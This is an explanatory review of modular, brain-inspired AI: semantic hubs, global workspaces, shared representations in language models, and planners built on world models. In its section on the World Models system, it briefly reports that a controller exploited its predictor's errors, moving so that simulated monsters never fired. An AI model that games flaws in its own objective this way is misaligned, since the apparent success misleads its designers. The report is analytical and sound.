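The networks learned 16 made-up objects, each with 12 features in each of three artificial senses. Within any one sense, the objects fell into misleading groups, and the grouping that best described them overall appeared only across all three. A network received an object's features in one sense and had to produce its features in all of them. Training continued until every output was within 0.2 of its correct value, so all seven designs ended with the same accuracy.

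The researchers therefore compared what the networks had learned internally. They calculated how similar each pair of objects $a$ and $b$ was across all 36 features, then how similar the two objects' patterns of activity were in each hidden region $r$. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, in whichever region matched best:

$$\text{score} = \max_{r}\; \mathrm{corr}_{a,b}\Big( \mathrm{corr}(x_a, x_b),\; \mathrm{corr}(h^r_a, h^r_b) \Big)$$

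Here $x_a$ is the full list of features of object $a$, and $h^r_a$ is the activity the object causes in region $r$. A score of 1 would mean the region captured the true grouping exactly.

In further simulations, each network also received a task signal indicating which sense it should answer in, and had to keep the other outputs silent. The researchers ran each design 80 times. The table gives the average change in score that each design feature produced, taken as the midpoint of the reported confidence interval.

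| Change to the design | No task signal | Task signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs for pairs of senses replace direct links | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| One hub for all three senses replaces hubs for pairs | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| An extra layer separates the senses from the single hub | No clear change | +0.14 |
| A few shortcuts join the senses directly to the deep hub | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Hubs for pairs accompany the deep single hub | −0.18 | −0.37 |

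The best design had a single deep hub and a few shortcuts, about one in 24 of the possible connections between the senses and the hub. The last row of the table is the most surprising, because extra places for the senses to meet did not help. Jackson and colleagues explain that hubs for pairs of senses offer shorter routes, so training does little to develop the route through the central hub, and the network never brings all three senses together.

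The shortcuts do not cause the same problem because they lead to the hub instead of around it. They also speed up learning. In a deep network, the error signal passes back through several layers and may fade on the way. In the simulations without a task signal, the extra layer added about 18,000 passes through the training data, and the shortcuts saved about 14,000 of them.

The network with direct links and no hub learned fastest and reached the same accuracy on its training examples. A hub was therefore not needed to learn the associations and mattered only for the quality of the concepts. Jackson and colleagues also taught the trained networks new facts and measured how well these spread to other contexts. The designs ranked in the same order on this test as they did by score, which links the internal measure to a modest form of transfer.

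### Choosing the knowledge a task needs

A person who knows a lot about an object needs only a little of that knowledge at a time. Lambon Ralph gives the example of using a knife to make a cheese and chutney sandwich. The cook uses it to open a packet, cut bread, spread butter and then scoop chutney. To scoop, the cook has to ignore the knife's usual function completely.

The theory of controlled semantic cognition assigns this selection to a separate system. *Controlled semantic cognition relies upon dynamic and flexible interactions* (Chiou, Humphreys and colleagues, 2018) describes a hub and spokes that represent knowledge, and a control system, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, that monitors and adjusts their activity. The prefrontal cortex also inspires the planning modules described in a later section.

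Damage to the control system causes semantic aphasia, which produces different errors from semantic dementia. According to Jackson and colleagues, a patient with semantic aphasia may call a squirrel "acorn", which is related to the squirrel but wrong for the task. A patient with semantic dementia is more likely to call a zebra "horse", which is an animal name but the wrong one.

In the simulations, three control units supplied the task signal. Jackson and colleagues first connected these units to every layer, and in the best design training gave them weaker connections to the hub than to the outer layers. When the researchers tried one connection point at a time, the score was about 0.32 lower with control acting on the hub than on the spokes. They argue that the hub has to stay insulated from the current task, or it will learn different representations of the same object for different tasks.

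To imitate the two conditions, they either added noise to the control units or removed up to 35% of the connections to, from and within the hub, matching the damage so that total errors were equal. Noise in the control units produced more features from the wrong sense, like "acorn", while damage to the hub produced more wrong features from the right sense, like "horse". These results are a reason to keep knowledge and control in separate modules, although the networks had only 60 hidden units.

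The study also has limits beyond the size of its networks. Jackson and colleagues built the artificial objects so that the most important grouping ran across all three senses, and they scored each network on how well it found that grouping. This setup favours a single hub. If the useful patterns in real experience mostly link two senses, such as lip movements and speech sounds, hubs for pairs might do better than they did here. The main comparison also tested all the designs on objects they had trained on, so it gives little evidence about how they handle new objects.

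Recordings from electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy offer some independent support for the winning network. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) compares the two. The patients watched short videos and judged either whether the actor was a man or a woman, which requires concepts of people, or which of two actions the actor performed, which does not. The tip of the temporal lobe responded mainly in the first task. Signals reached it from a neighbouring area and then travelled back, much as they pass between the network's two layers. Some connections also looked like the predicted shortcuts from visual areas.

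The match is incomplete because the analysis covered only vision in the right hemisphere. Jackson and Tiesinga also led the two studies that the paper compares, so independent researchers have yet to confirm the resemblance.

### One hub or several

Some researchers reject the idea of a single hub. Supporters of the distributed view still agree with Wernicke that direct links between the senses are enough. Others propose several "convergence zones", each joining particular senses. These zones resemble the hubs for pairs of senses that performed poorly in the simulations.

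Another proposal divides the work by type of relationship, with the anterior temporal lobe handling categories, such as the one that includes knives and swords, and an area of the parietal lobe handling events and associations, such as a knife being used with butter. Hoffman and colleagues argue that one hub can do both. They trained a hub network to predict upcoming words and to link words with sensory features, and both kinds of relationship appeared in the same representation. The network also transferred knowledge from language to perception. It linked abstract words to the senses through the concrete words that accompanied them, although its training never directly paired abstract words with sensory features. A word like "direction" might in this way become connected to pointing or steering.

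*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (Varma, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues of 33 people with semantic dementia. The study found that the left anterior temporal lobe selectively supported abstract knowledge of words, while the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, contributed to both verbal and non-verbal knowledge. These findings suggest that several specialised regions share the role of the semantic hub.

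### Building a shared workspace into AI

The best-known artificial designs with a built-in hub draw on a different theory, global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for a workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts whatever wins to all of them. Like a semantic hub, the workspace connects every module to a common centre, but it mainly shares what matters at the moment, while the hub holds lasting knowledge.

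In 2021 Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a way to build a workspace from existing neural networks, such as an image recogniser and a language model. Each network has its own internal code, so new encoders and decoders would translate each code into a shared space and back. An attention mechanism would select which network's content enters the workspace.

Their plan needs few matched examples because the networks can check their own translations. The system translates a picture $a$ into language and then back into a picture, and training penalises any difference from the original:

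$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \Big\lVert\, d_A\big(e_B(d_B(e_A(a)))\big) - a \,\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ stands for vision and $B$ for language, and no captions are needed. But a perfect round trip does not guarantee a correct translation. A system that calls every circle "square" and turns every "square" back into a circle would have no round-trip error, so some matched examples are needed to establish the correct meanings.

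Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen later tested the idea on images and descriptions of them. Their system learned to translate between the two with four to seven times fewer matched pairs than a system trained only on matched pairs. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either the shared workspace or the round-trip training. The gain therefore came partly from the round-trip training, which has no particular connection to the brain.

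In 2024 Maytié, Devillers and colleagues trained a program to act in a simulated environment that it perceived as a list of numbers, such as its position and angle, and then gave it camera images of the same environment instead. With a workspace between the senses and the decision-making part, the program could use the images without further training. Transfer from images to numbers also worked. A representation trained only to place matching images and number lists close together, with no broadcast back to the senses, did not transfer in the same way. This is some of the clearest evidence that a built-in hub can help a system to generalise. However, both experiments used only two sources and simple artificial scenes, so they could not test the saving in links that makes a hub attractive when there are many senses.

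In 2021, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues used a workspace for a different purpose, to limit communication within a network. In a standard transformer, every position in the input exchanges information with every other, so 100 positions need 10,000 comparisons. In their design, the positions, or separate modules in other networks, communicate through a small set of memory slots. The modules compete to write to the slots, and all of them then read the result. With 100 modules and eight slots, writing and reading take 800 comparisons each. They reported that this worked better than unrestricted communication on several tasks, including answering questions about relations between shapes and tracking hidden objects. They argue that the limited capacity encourages modules to specialise. Their modules did not correspond to different senses, so the result supports a narrow shared channel rather than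 a store of meanings.

Varma's model, which dates from August 2026, is closer to the brain's semantic hub. It gives every object in view its own prediction module and adds another for the scene as a whole. A vision hub combines them, a language hub handles letters or speech sounds and words, and a central hub modelled on the anterior temporal lobe joins vision and language. Each module adjusts its internal state $z$ to lower an energy:

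$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon_y^{\top} \Pi_y\, \epsilon_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon_z^{\top} \Pi_z\, \epsilon_z$$

The error $\epsilon_y$ is the gap between the sensory input and the input implied by the state, and $\epsilon_z$ is the gap between the state and the module's earlier prediction. The matrices $\Pi_y$ and $\Pi_z$ weight these errors. For example, a driver ignoring a roadside billboard corresponds to a small $\Pi_y$ for the billboard's module in the vision hub.

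The central hub then influences each module's next prediction without overwriting the module's state. A word can therefore change what the system expects to see, while vision and language each run at their own pace. Varma presents the several hubs as a version of the distributed view, but they fit it only loosely, because the lower hubs mostly combine information within vision or within language and only the central hub joins the two. The paper derives explanations of known effects in perception and reading and proposes experiments, but it lists no trained system among its contributions that could be compared with a network without a hub.

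### Language models that develop a hub

Varma contrasts this design with large language models, arguing that their internal states reflect only the statistics of language. But many current models also take images or sound, and some evidence suggests that they combine these with text in a common representation. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in ordinary transformers with no built-in hub.

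The hypothesis says that inputs with the same meaning produce similar internal states, whatever form the inputs take. High similarity is hard to interpret by itself, because unrelated inputs may also look alike to a model. Wu and colleagues therefore used a relative test:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w_1), M(w_2)\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w_1), M(u_2)\big)$$

$M$ gives the model's internal state at a chosen layer. The inputs $w_1$ and $w_2$ mean the same thing in different forms, such as an English sentence and its Chinese translation, and $u_2$ is an unrelated input in the same form as $w_2$.

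They also proposed that the type of data that dominates training, usually English, anchors the shared representation. To test this they used the logit lens, a technique that an online writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model turns the state of its last layer into a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be part of a word). The logit lens applies the same final step to the state $h_t^{\ell}$ of an earlier layer $\ell$:

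$$p(\cdot \mid h_t^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(O\, h_t^{\ell}\big)$$

$O$ is the model's table of output words, softmax converts scores into probabilities, and $t$ is the position in the text. The result shows which word each layer's state is closest to.

Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, hidden states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3, a model trained mostly on English, read 1,000 Chinese passages, its states from layer 17 to about layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse when it read English. BLOOM, trained on many languages, had no clear dominant language but still gave translations similar states, so a shared representation does not depend on a dominant language.

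Other kinds of input gave similar results:

- **Arithmetic.** "5+3" had a state close to that of "five plus three", and closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different answer.
- **Code.** After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured the English word "and", although the next item in the list had to follow.
- **Images.** States for photographs were closer to their own captions than to others. When the model LLaVA saw a plain coloured image, the closest word in its middle layers was the name of the colour in up to about 20% of cases.
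- **Sound.** Recordings in the model SALMONN had states closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels.

To test whether the models use these similar states or whether the similarity is only a by-product of training, Wu and colleagues changed the states with English words and checked whether the output changed to match. For sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between "two" and "three" to the state of Llama-2 or Llama-3 just before the final number. At the best setting, more than 90% of the outputs changed to the form "4=1+2+1", so the models adjusted the rest of the sum to fit the new number. In a second test, using the English words "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 pieces of code from a call with one argument to a call with two. The third test used Chameleon, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers replaced one of two colours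 in its states for an image with the word for a different colour, and Chameleon correctly named both the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of cases.

The interventions are strong evidence that the models use the shared representation. The evidence that it improves generalisation is weaker, because the study had no comparison model without such a representation. In LLaVA, the similarity between images and text may also come partly from the image encoder, which had already been trained to match pictures to captions. Chameleon does not have this problem because it learned images and text together from the start, and its states for whole images also matched their captions. But its states for individual image patches did not match the labels of the objects in them significantly better than random labels.

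Wu and colleagues warn that models may carry over biases from English text when they handle other languages through English, and that English number words may be a poor basis for arithmetic.

Later work suggests that larger models share more of their internal features between languages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model.

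Sharing between vision and language seems less complete. Also in 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that vision-language models did better on tasks given as text than on equivalent tasks given as images. Largely separate parts of the network handled the two versions, though they did similar work. Image states came to resemble the matching text states only in the later layers, too late to help much with the answer. Copying those later states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap.

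## Separate modules for predicting the world and choosing actions

A semantic hub holds knowledge of what things are, but a system that acts also needs to know what its actions will do. Some designers use one module to predict the effects of actions and a separate control module to choose among them. They expect this division to help with new goals, because an action usually has the same effect whatever the goal is. In simulated mazes, a system built this way found routes through unfamiliar layouts where networks that choose actions directly failed. But it needed far more computation for each action, and it did worse than those networks when training data were plentiful and good.

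### Forward and inverse models in the brain

The idea comes from research on movement. Signals from the eyes and skin take roughly a tenth of a second to affect a movement, so a person who relied on them alone during a fast reach would always be correcting an out-of-date position. A forward model avoids the delay by using a copy of each command to the muscles to predict the result. An inverse model turns a desired movement into the command that would produce it, so it can serve as a controller.

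Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, explain why forward models are easier to learn than inverse models. The senses soon show what a command did, so a forward model can be corrected by comparing its prediction with the result. The senses don't show what the correct muscle command would have been, so an inverse model needs another source of error. In the 1980s Kawato's group proposed that it learns from the corrections that feedback circuits make during a movement. If the arm falls short and feedback adds force, the inverse model's original command should have been stronger.

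Many neuroscientists place the forward models in the cerebellum and think that other circuits choose the command. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* (Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) reviews physiological, behavioural and anatomical evidence for forward models in the part of the cerebellum that evolved most recently. Kawato holds that the cerebellum also contains inverse models, which would put prediction and control in the same structure. The evidence for inverse models there is mixed. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* describes recordings from the cerebellum's Purkinje cells that fit an inverse model during eye movements. It also describes a study in which most of these cells did not change their firing with the type of force, although cells in an inverse model should. Some researchers reject internal models altogether, as the first section explained.

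### MOSAIC

Lifting a full kettle takes different motor commands from lifting an empty one. A single controller would have to work for every object or adapt each time the object changed. In 1998 Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed that the brain instead has many pairs of forward and inverse models, each pair suited to a few conditions. They called the model MOSAIC, short for modular selection and identification for control.

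Kawato and Cortese support the case for modules with a rough calculation. A classical estimate of a learner's error on new data is its number of adjustable quantities divided by twice its number of examples. One small zone of the cerebellum has at least a billion adjustable connections, and collecting that many examples at one per second would take more than 30 years. A small module would need far fewer. Kawato and Cortese acknowledge that newer theory, inspired by deep learning, sets a much weaker requirement, so the calculation favours modules but doesn't show that the brain needs them.

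Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, published the first simulations. Each predictor $i$ forecasts the next state $\hat{x}^i$ from the current state and the command. The system then scores each pair by how close its forecast came to the actual state $x$:

$$\lambda^i = \frac{\pi^i \, l^i}{\sum_j \pi^j \, l^j}, \qquad l^i = e^{-|x - \hat{x}^i|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

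The score $\lambda^i$ is the pair's responsibility. The term $\pi^i$ is a guess made before the movement from cues such as the object's shape, and $\sigma$ sets how harshly the system treats errors. The final command is an average of all the controllers' commands, weighted by responsibility:

$$u = \sum_i \lambda^i u^i$$

Suppose a person lifts a milk carton that looks full. One pair of models, a predictor and a controller, suits a full carton and calls for 10 newtons of force. Another pair suits a nearly empty carton and calls for 2. Based on the carton's appearance, the pairs start with weights, or responsibilities, of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first combined command is 8.4 newtons. The carton shoots upwards, which matches the "empty" prediction exactly and is $2\sigma$ away from the "full" one. The responsibility of the "full" pair falls to 0.35, which lowers the command to 4.8 newtons. Responsibility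 also controls how much each pair learns, so each learns mainly from the conditions it already predicts best.

In the simulations, an arm followed a path for 30 seconds while holding an object that changed every five seconds. Three pairs, each with a predictor and a controller, started with random weights, and after 200 trials each pair had specialised in a different object. The predictors' weights implied masses of 1.00, 5.01 and 8.00 kilograms, against true values of 1, 5 and 8. The controllers were slightly less accurate, at 1.07, 5.01 and 7.87, because their learning depended on how well the predictors divided the objects among the pairs.

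When Haruno and colleagues gave a heavy object the shape that had always gone with a light one, the system began with the wrong controller and switched soon after the movement started. They also trained four pairs on four objects, then tested a new object that mixed the properties of the four in the proportions 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. The pairs' average responsibilities were 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, and the arm controlled the new object about as well as the familiar ones.

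This generalisation works because the force needed for each object was a sum of terms proportional to its mass, damping and stiffness, so averaging the controllers gives the right command for an object with average properties. Many real objects, such as a half-full bucket that sloshes, do not follow this rule. Responsibilities are also positive and add up to 1, so the system can mix controllers for familiar objects but cannot extrapolate to an object heavier than any it has met. Haruno and colleagues expected worse results in that case. They reported better learning than in an earlier modular design in which one network assigned the work, but they did not compare MOSAIC with a monolithic network.

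There is some evidence that people do something similar. Wolpert and Philipp Vetter found in 2000 that when people were unsure which of two familiar conditions applied, their movements fell between those suited to each, as they would if people were taking a weighted average. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* cites brain scans showing separate patterns of activity in the cerebellum for different learned relationships between vision and movement.

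### Planning with a learned predictor

MOSAIC's controllers learn which command suits each situation. An AI system can also work out its actions afresh by trying them on its predictor, which requires three parts:

- **A predictor**, $z' = f(z, a)$, which gives the next state $z'$ that follows from taking action $a$ in state $z$.
- **A cost**, which measures how far a state is from the goal.
- **A search**, which runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

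Researchers call such a predictor a world model. Monty's designers wrote by hand a simple rule for updating its sensor's location after a movement. A planner can also use a language model as its predictor, as the next section describes.

The alternative is a policy, a function that maps the current state directly to an action. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward.

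Consider a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a goal in cell 5. A policy that trains here will learn "go right" in every cell. A predictor learns instead that "right" adds 1 to the cell number and "left" subtracts 1, except at the ends. Now someone moves the goal to cell 1. The policy still goes right and never arrives. The planner keeps the same predictor and changes only the cost. From cell 3, with two moves to plan and a cost equal to the total distance from the goal after each move, it compares four sequences:

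| Moves | Predicted cells | Cost with goal in cell 5 | Cost with goal in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 4, 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Right, left | 4, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Left, right | 2, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Left, left | 2, 1 | 7 | 1 |

The best plan changes from "right, right" to "left, left" without any further learning.

The example favours the planner. A fairer comparison would use a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an additional input and could learn both directions if it trained with goals at both ends. The planner also needs a predictor trained on leftward moves, which would be missing from the data of an agent that always went right. If someone blocks cell 2, the predictor is wrong and the plan fails, but the system then has to correct its forecasts only for moves into that cell.

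### How small errors add up

A plan that looks many steps ahead feeds each forecast into the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose a predictor gets 98% of single steps right, its errors are independent, and any wrong step ruins the rest of the forecast. The chance that a 20-step forecast is right throughout is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

For 100 steps it is about 13%.

When states are continuous, such as positions, a forecast is never exactly right, and what matters is how each step changes the errors already made. If every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $L$, then after $H$ steps the error is at most

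$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

With an error of 1 millimetre per step and 20 steps, the limit is 20 millimetres when $L = 1$, 187 millimetres when $L = 1.2$, and 5 millimetres when $L = 0.8$. A marble settling into a bowl behaves like the $L = 0.8$ case, because different starting points end up in the same place, while a pencil balanced on its tip behaves like the $L = 1.2$ case.

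Planners usually limit the effect of prediction errors through model predictive control, which means carrying out only the first action or first few, observing the real result and searching again. This prevents old errors from building up, but it doesn't help when a choice depends on consequences many steps away. Searching also takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of 20 actions, so most planners test a sample and refine the best ones.

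### From World Models to robots

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system called World Models for simple video games. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list, and a tiny controller chose the actions. On a car-racing game with randomly generated tracks, the full system scored 906. Without the prediction network it scored 632. A somewhat larger controller raised that to 788, so the extra capacity did not fully replace the predictor.

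Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller for another game entirely inside the predictor's simulation of it, and the controller worked in the real game. At first, the controller exploited the predictor's mistakes, for example by moving so that simulated monsters never fired. They made the simulation more random so that such tricks became unreliable. Any planner has the same problem, because searching for the best predicted outcome favours plans whose results the predictor overestimates.

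DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, predicts only what a planner needs: the reward, the likely best moves and the chance of winning. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the games' rules to use in its search. But its predictor learns about one particular reward, so it would not carry over to a new goal as easily as the predictor in the corridor.

The Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, which began in 2019, train a policy on sequences generated by their predictor. The policy then acts without search, which makes it fast, but it needs more of this training for each new goal. The third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned to collect them using only recorded play, but succeeded in fewer than 1% of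 attempts.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an architecture with separate modules for perception, prediction, cost, action and short-term memory, and a configurator that adjusts the others to the current task. Its predictor forecasts an abstract representation of the next state instead of a picture, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. LeCun named this kind of predictor a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

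Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) put part of the plan into practice. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, and a predictor then learned the effects of a robot arm's actions from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system searched for actions whose predicted result resembled the picture. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from the same year, only predicts. It turns a written description into a world that a person can explore for a few minutes, but it needs a separate agent to choose actions.

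### Planners and policies in unfamiliar mazes

These successes do not show whether planning with a learned model generalises better than a direct policy. Testing this requires training both on the same data. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, comparing one planner with five direct methods on 23 datasets of recorded movements without rewards.

The planner follows LeCun's design. An encoder $h$ turns the current picture into a state $\hat{z}_0$, a predictor $f$ forecasts later states, and the cost adds up their distances from the encoded goal $s_g$:

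$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert h(s_g) - f(\hat{z}_t, a_t) \big\rVert$$

Training reduces the gap between predicted and actual states. The encoder could close this gap by giving every picture the same state, so the researchers added terms to the training objective that force states to vary and require that the action be recoverable from the states before and after it.

In one environment, a dot had to reach a goal in another room through a single door. The table gives success rates after training on three million recorded steps, first for good recordings and then for recordings in which the dot never went through the door.

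| Method | Good recordings | No recording passes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

With good recordings, the planner came last. When the recordings contained no door crossings, it did better than most of the direct methods, though its lead over HIQL was small compared with the variation between the three training runs. HILP performed perfectly in both cases. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, then learns a policy that can move through it in any direction. A well-chosen representation can therefore help more than a separate predictor.

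The planner did best when data were scarce, succeeding almost 50% of the time after only a few thousand recorded steps. It also adapted to a new task when Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, so that the dot tried to get away from a pursuer. The planner escaped more successfully than HILP, and the other four methods could not attempt the task because they can only move towards a goal.

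The test of new layouts used four-by-four mazes with random walls. The methods were trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes and then tested on mazes they had never seen. The planner succeeded reliably even after training on five mazes, while the direct methods failed. The direct methods' performance dropped further as the test mazes became less like the training ones. All six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested on a single maze, so the new layouts caused the failures.

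The likely reason is that the predictor only has to learn what happens when a ball hits a wall, which is the same in every maze, whereas the best direction from a given spot depends on the whole layout. But the planner's network was also unusually well suited to the mazes. It was a small convolutional network that kept the maze as a grid, so each forecast depended mainly on nearby cells. The direct methods used standard implementations with different networks, so some of the planner's advantage may come from this local design rather than from separating prediction and control.

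The planner was also about 100 times slower than one of the direct methods, taking 13.4 seconds to run 200 steps compared with 0.12 seconds. Sobal and colleagues point out that they tested only simple navigation and that the results may not carry over to physical robots.

### An insect-inspired controller without a predictor

Modules can also divide up the choice of action itself. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an agent with a layout based on an insect's brain. One module keeps track of heading, as a brain region called the central complex appears to do in insects. Another, modelled on the insect's mushroom body, stores associations with only 32 of 512 units active. A command module combines their signals, and four small controllers propose actions for steadying the agent, avoiding things, approaching them and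 exploring. An arbiter blends the four proposals, much as MOSAIC does, but its weights are learned from reward rather than based on the accuracy of forecasts.

The agent had to find food in a flat simulated world while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Staples compared the modular controller with a recurrent network, which has memory, and a feedforward network, which does not. All three were similar in size, with between 438,000 and 476,000 parameters. The table shows the average total reward per episode and its standard deviation across training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

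| Controller | Three runs | Six runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | −515 ± 471 | −2,799 ± 964 |
| Recurrent | −987 ± 1,244 | −3,778 ± 628 |
| Plain | −2,880 ± 718 | −4,728 ± 773 |

The modular controller had the best average in both experiments, but its spread overlapped with the recurrent network's. A standard statistical test on the six-run figures suggests that two equally good designs would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. The modular controller varied less than the recurrent network in the three-run experiment but more in the six-run one, which shows that three runs can establish little. The same designs scored far worse in the second experiment, and Staples does not explain why.

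The plain network is a weak baseline because its training broke down. The training method limits how far each update can change the policy, and about 97% of the plain network's updates hit that limit. Even the modular controller performed poorly in absolute terms. Its score of −2,799 is roughly what an agent would get by spending 100 of its 256 steps close to the predator, where it loses at least 25 points per step.

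Staples did not remove the modules one at a time, so the experiments do not show which of them helped. The modular controller's loss also included extra terms that encouraged the arbiter to pick one controller decisively. Staples did not test on unfamiliar layouts, so the results cover only learning speed on one task and leave open whether the controller generalises.

### A planner built on cognitive maps

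Another group of designs draws on how animals navigate. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes the view that an animal in a maze forms a cognitive map, which records how places connect and which actions lead from one to another. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is at particular locations, and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced ones. As an animal moves, hippocampal cells sometimes fire in sequences that represent locations ahead of it, as if following a route it might take.

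Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, turned this into a planner that learns without backpropagation, the usual method for sending errors back through a network's layers. It places states and actions in the same space, so that taking an action means adding a vector. A second matrix, $W$, learns which action caused each change of state. The planner then applies $W$ to the whole distance between its imagined state $\hat{s}_t$ and the goal $s^{*}$:

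$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{s}_t + V a_t, \qquad u_t = W\,(s^{*} - \hat{s}_t)$$

$V$ is the forward model and $W$ is the inverse model. The vector $u_t$ scores each action by how well it points towards the goal, and the planner takes the highest-scoring action available in the current state. In the corridor, "right" adds 1 and "left" subtracts 1. From cell 3 with the goal in cell 1, the difference is −2, so "left" scores highest, and the planner doesn't have to compare sequences of actions. Adding a little random noise to the scores makes the planner produce a different route each time, and a later step can pick the best one.

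On a network of 32 linked points, most of the routes the planner generated at low noise were as short as possible. With up to 160 points, its routes became slightly longer than those of exact search algorithms, but it visited far fewer points to find its first route and needed almost no extra time when the goal changed. In a flat arena, it planned paths through a quarter of the arena it had never explored, because the grid-like code extends into unvisited areas.

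The hardest test was a puzzle that required the planner to divide a silhouette into given blocks. After training on five-block silhouettes, it solved new eight-block ones with a success rate Lin and colleagues describe as near-perfect. When each method could make fewer than 20 attempts, the planner did substantially better than a reinforcement-learning network and a planner that used model predictive control.

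The planner succeeded partly because removing a block clears the same squares whatever else is in the picture, so the effects of actions add up, as the part prices did in the computer shop. The planner's state was the picture, and it mostly learned which squares each of the 664 possible moves clears. Lin and colleagues also added a rule that favours blocks sticking out from the silhouette, since there are fewer ways to fit those, and they report that it raises performance substantially. The comparison with other methods therefore tests the learned map and this hand-designed rule together. The rival planner searched only five moves ahead on puzzles that took eight, so it chose its first moves without reaching the end of the puzzle in its search.

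An agent that follows its sense of direction can also get stuck. To get around a U-shaped wall, it must first move away from the goal, and Lin and colleagues found that escaping such traps can require more noise, which may make the planner less stable. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, the researchers consider the work early-stage and do not intend it to rival large language models.

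*Vector Quantization in the Brain* (2025) describes a related world model with codes like those of grid cells. It can infer the actions that link a series of images and then apply the same actions from a different starting image, a simple form of skill transfer.

### Whether one network can learn both

The main objection to separate modules is that a single network might learn to predict and plan on its own. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network with no planning module on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly placed box can make the level impossible to finish. The network solved most unfamiliar levels and did better when it had extra time to compute before moving. Thomas Bush and colleagues later found that the activity of a network of this type contained plans for the boxes, and they could steer its behaviour by changing those plans. *Deep RL Needs Deep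 Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that had no explicit world model and foraged in a simulated world.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. It implies that a capable agent needs a predictive model, but the model need not be in a separate module.

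A separate predictor still has a practical advantage because a designer can replace the goal without retraining anything. But search at the moment of action may matter less than it appears. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues tested variants of MuZero in 2021 and found that planning helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better examples to learn from, and that it was not enough on its own for strong generalisation. Sobal and colleagues similarly suggest using a planner to train a fast policy when speed matters.

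The strongest reason to doubt that the maze results favour modules in general is that the methods trained on so few mazes. Sobal and colleagues used at most 40. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that direct policies for a simple platform game overfitted badly when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and slightly even with 16,000. Sobal's planner clearly needed less variety than the direct methods, but a direct policy trained on thousands of mazes might also have coped with new ones.

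## Planning modules modelled on the prefrontal cortex

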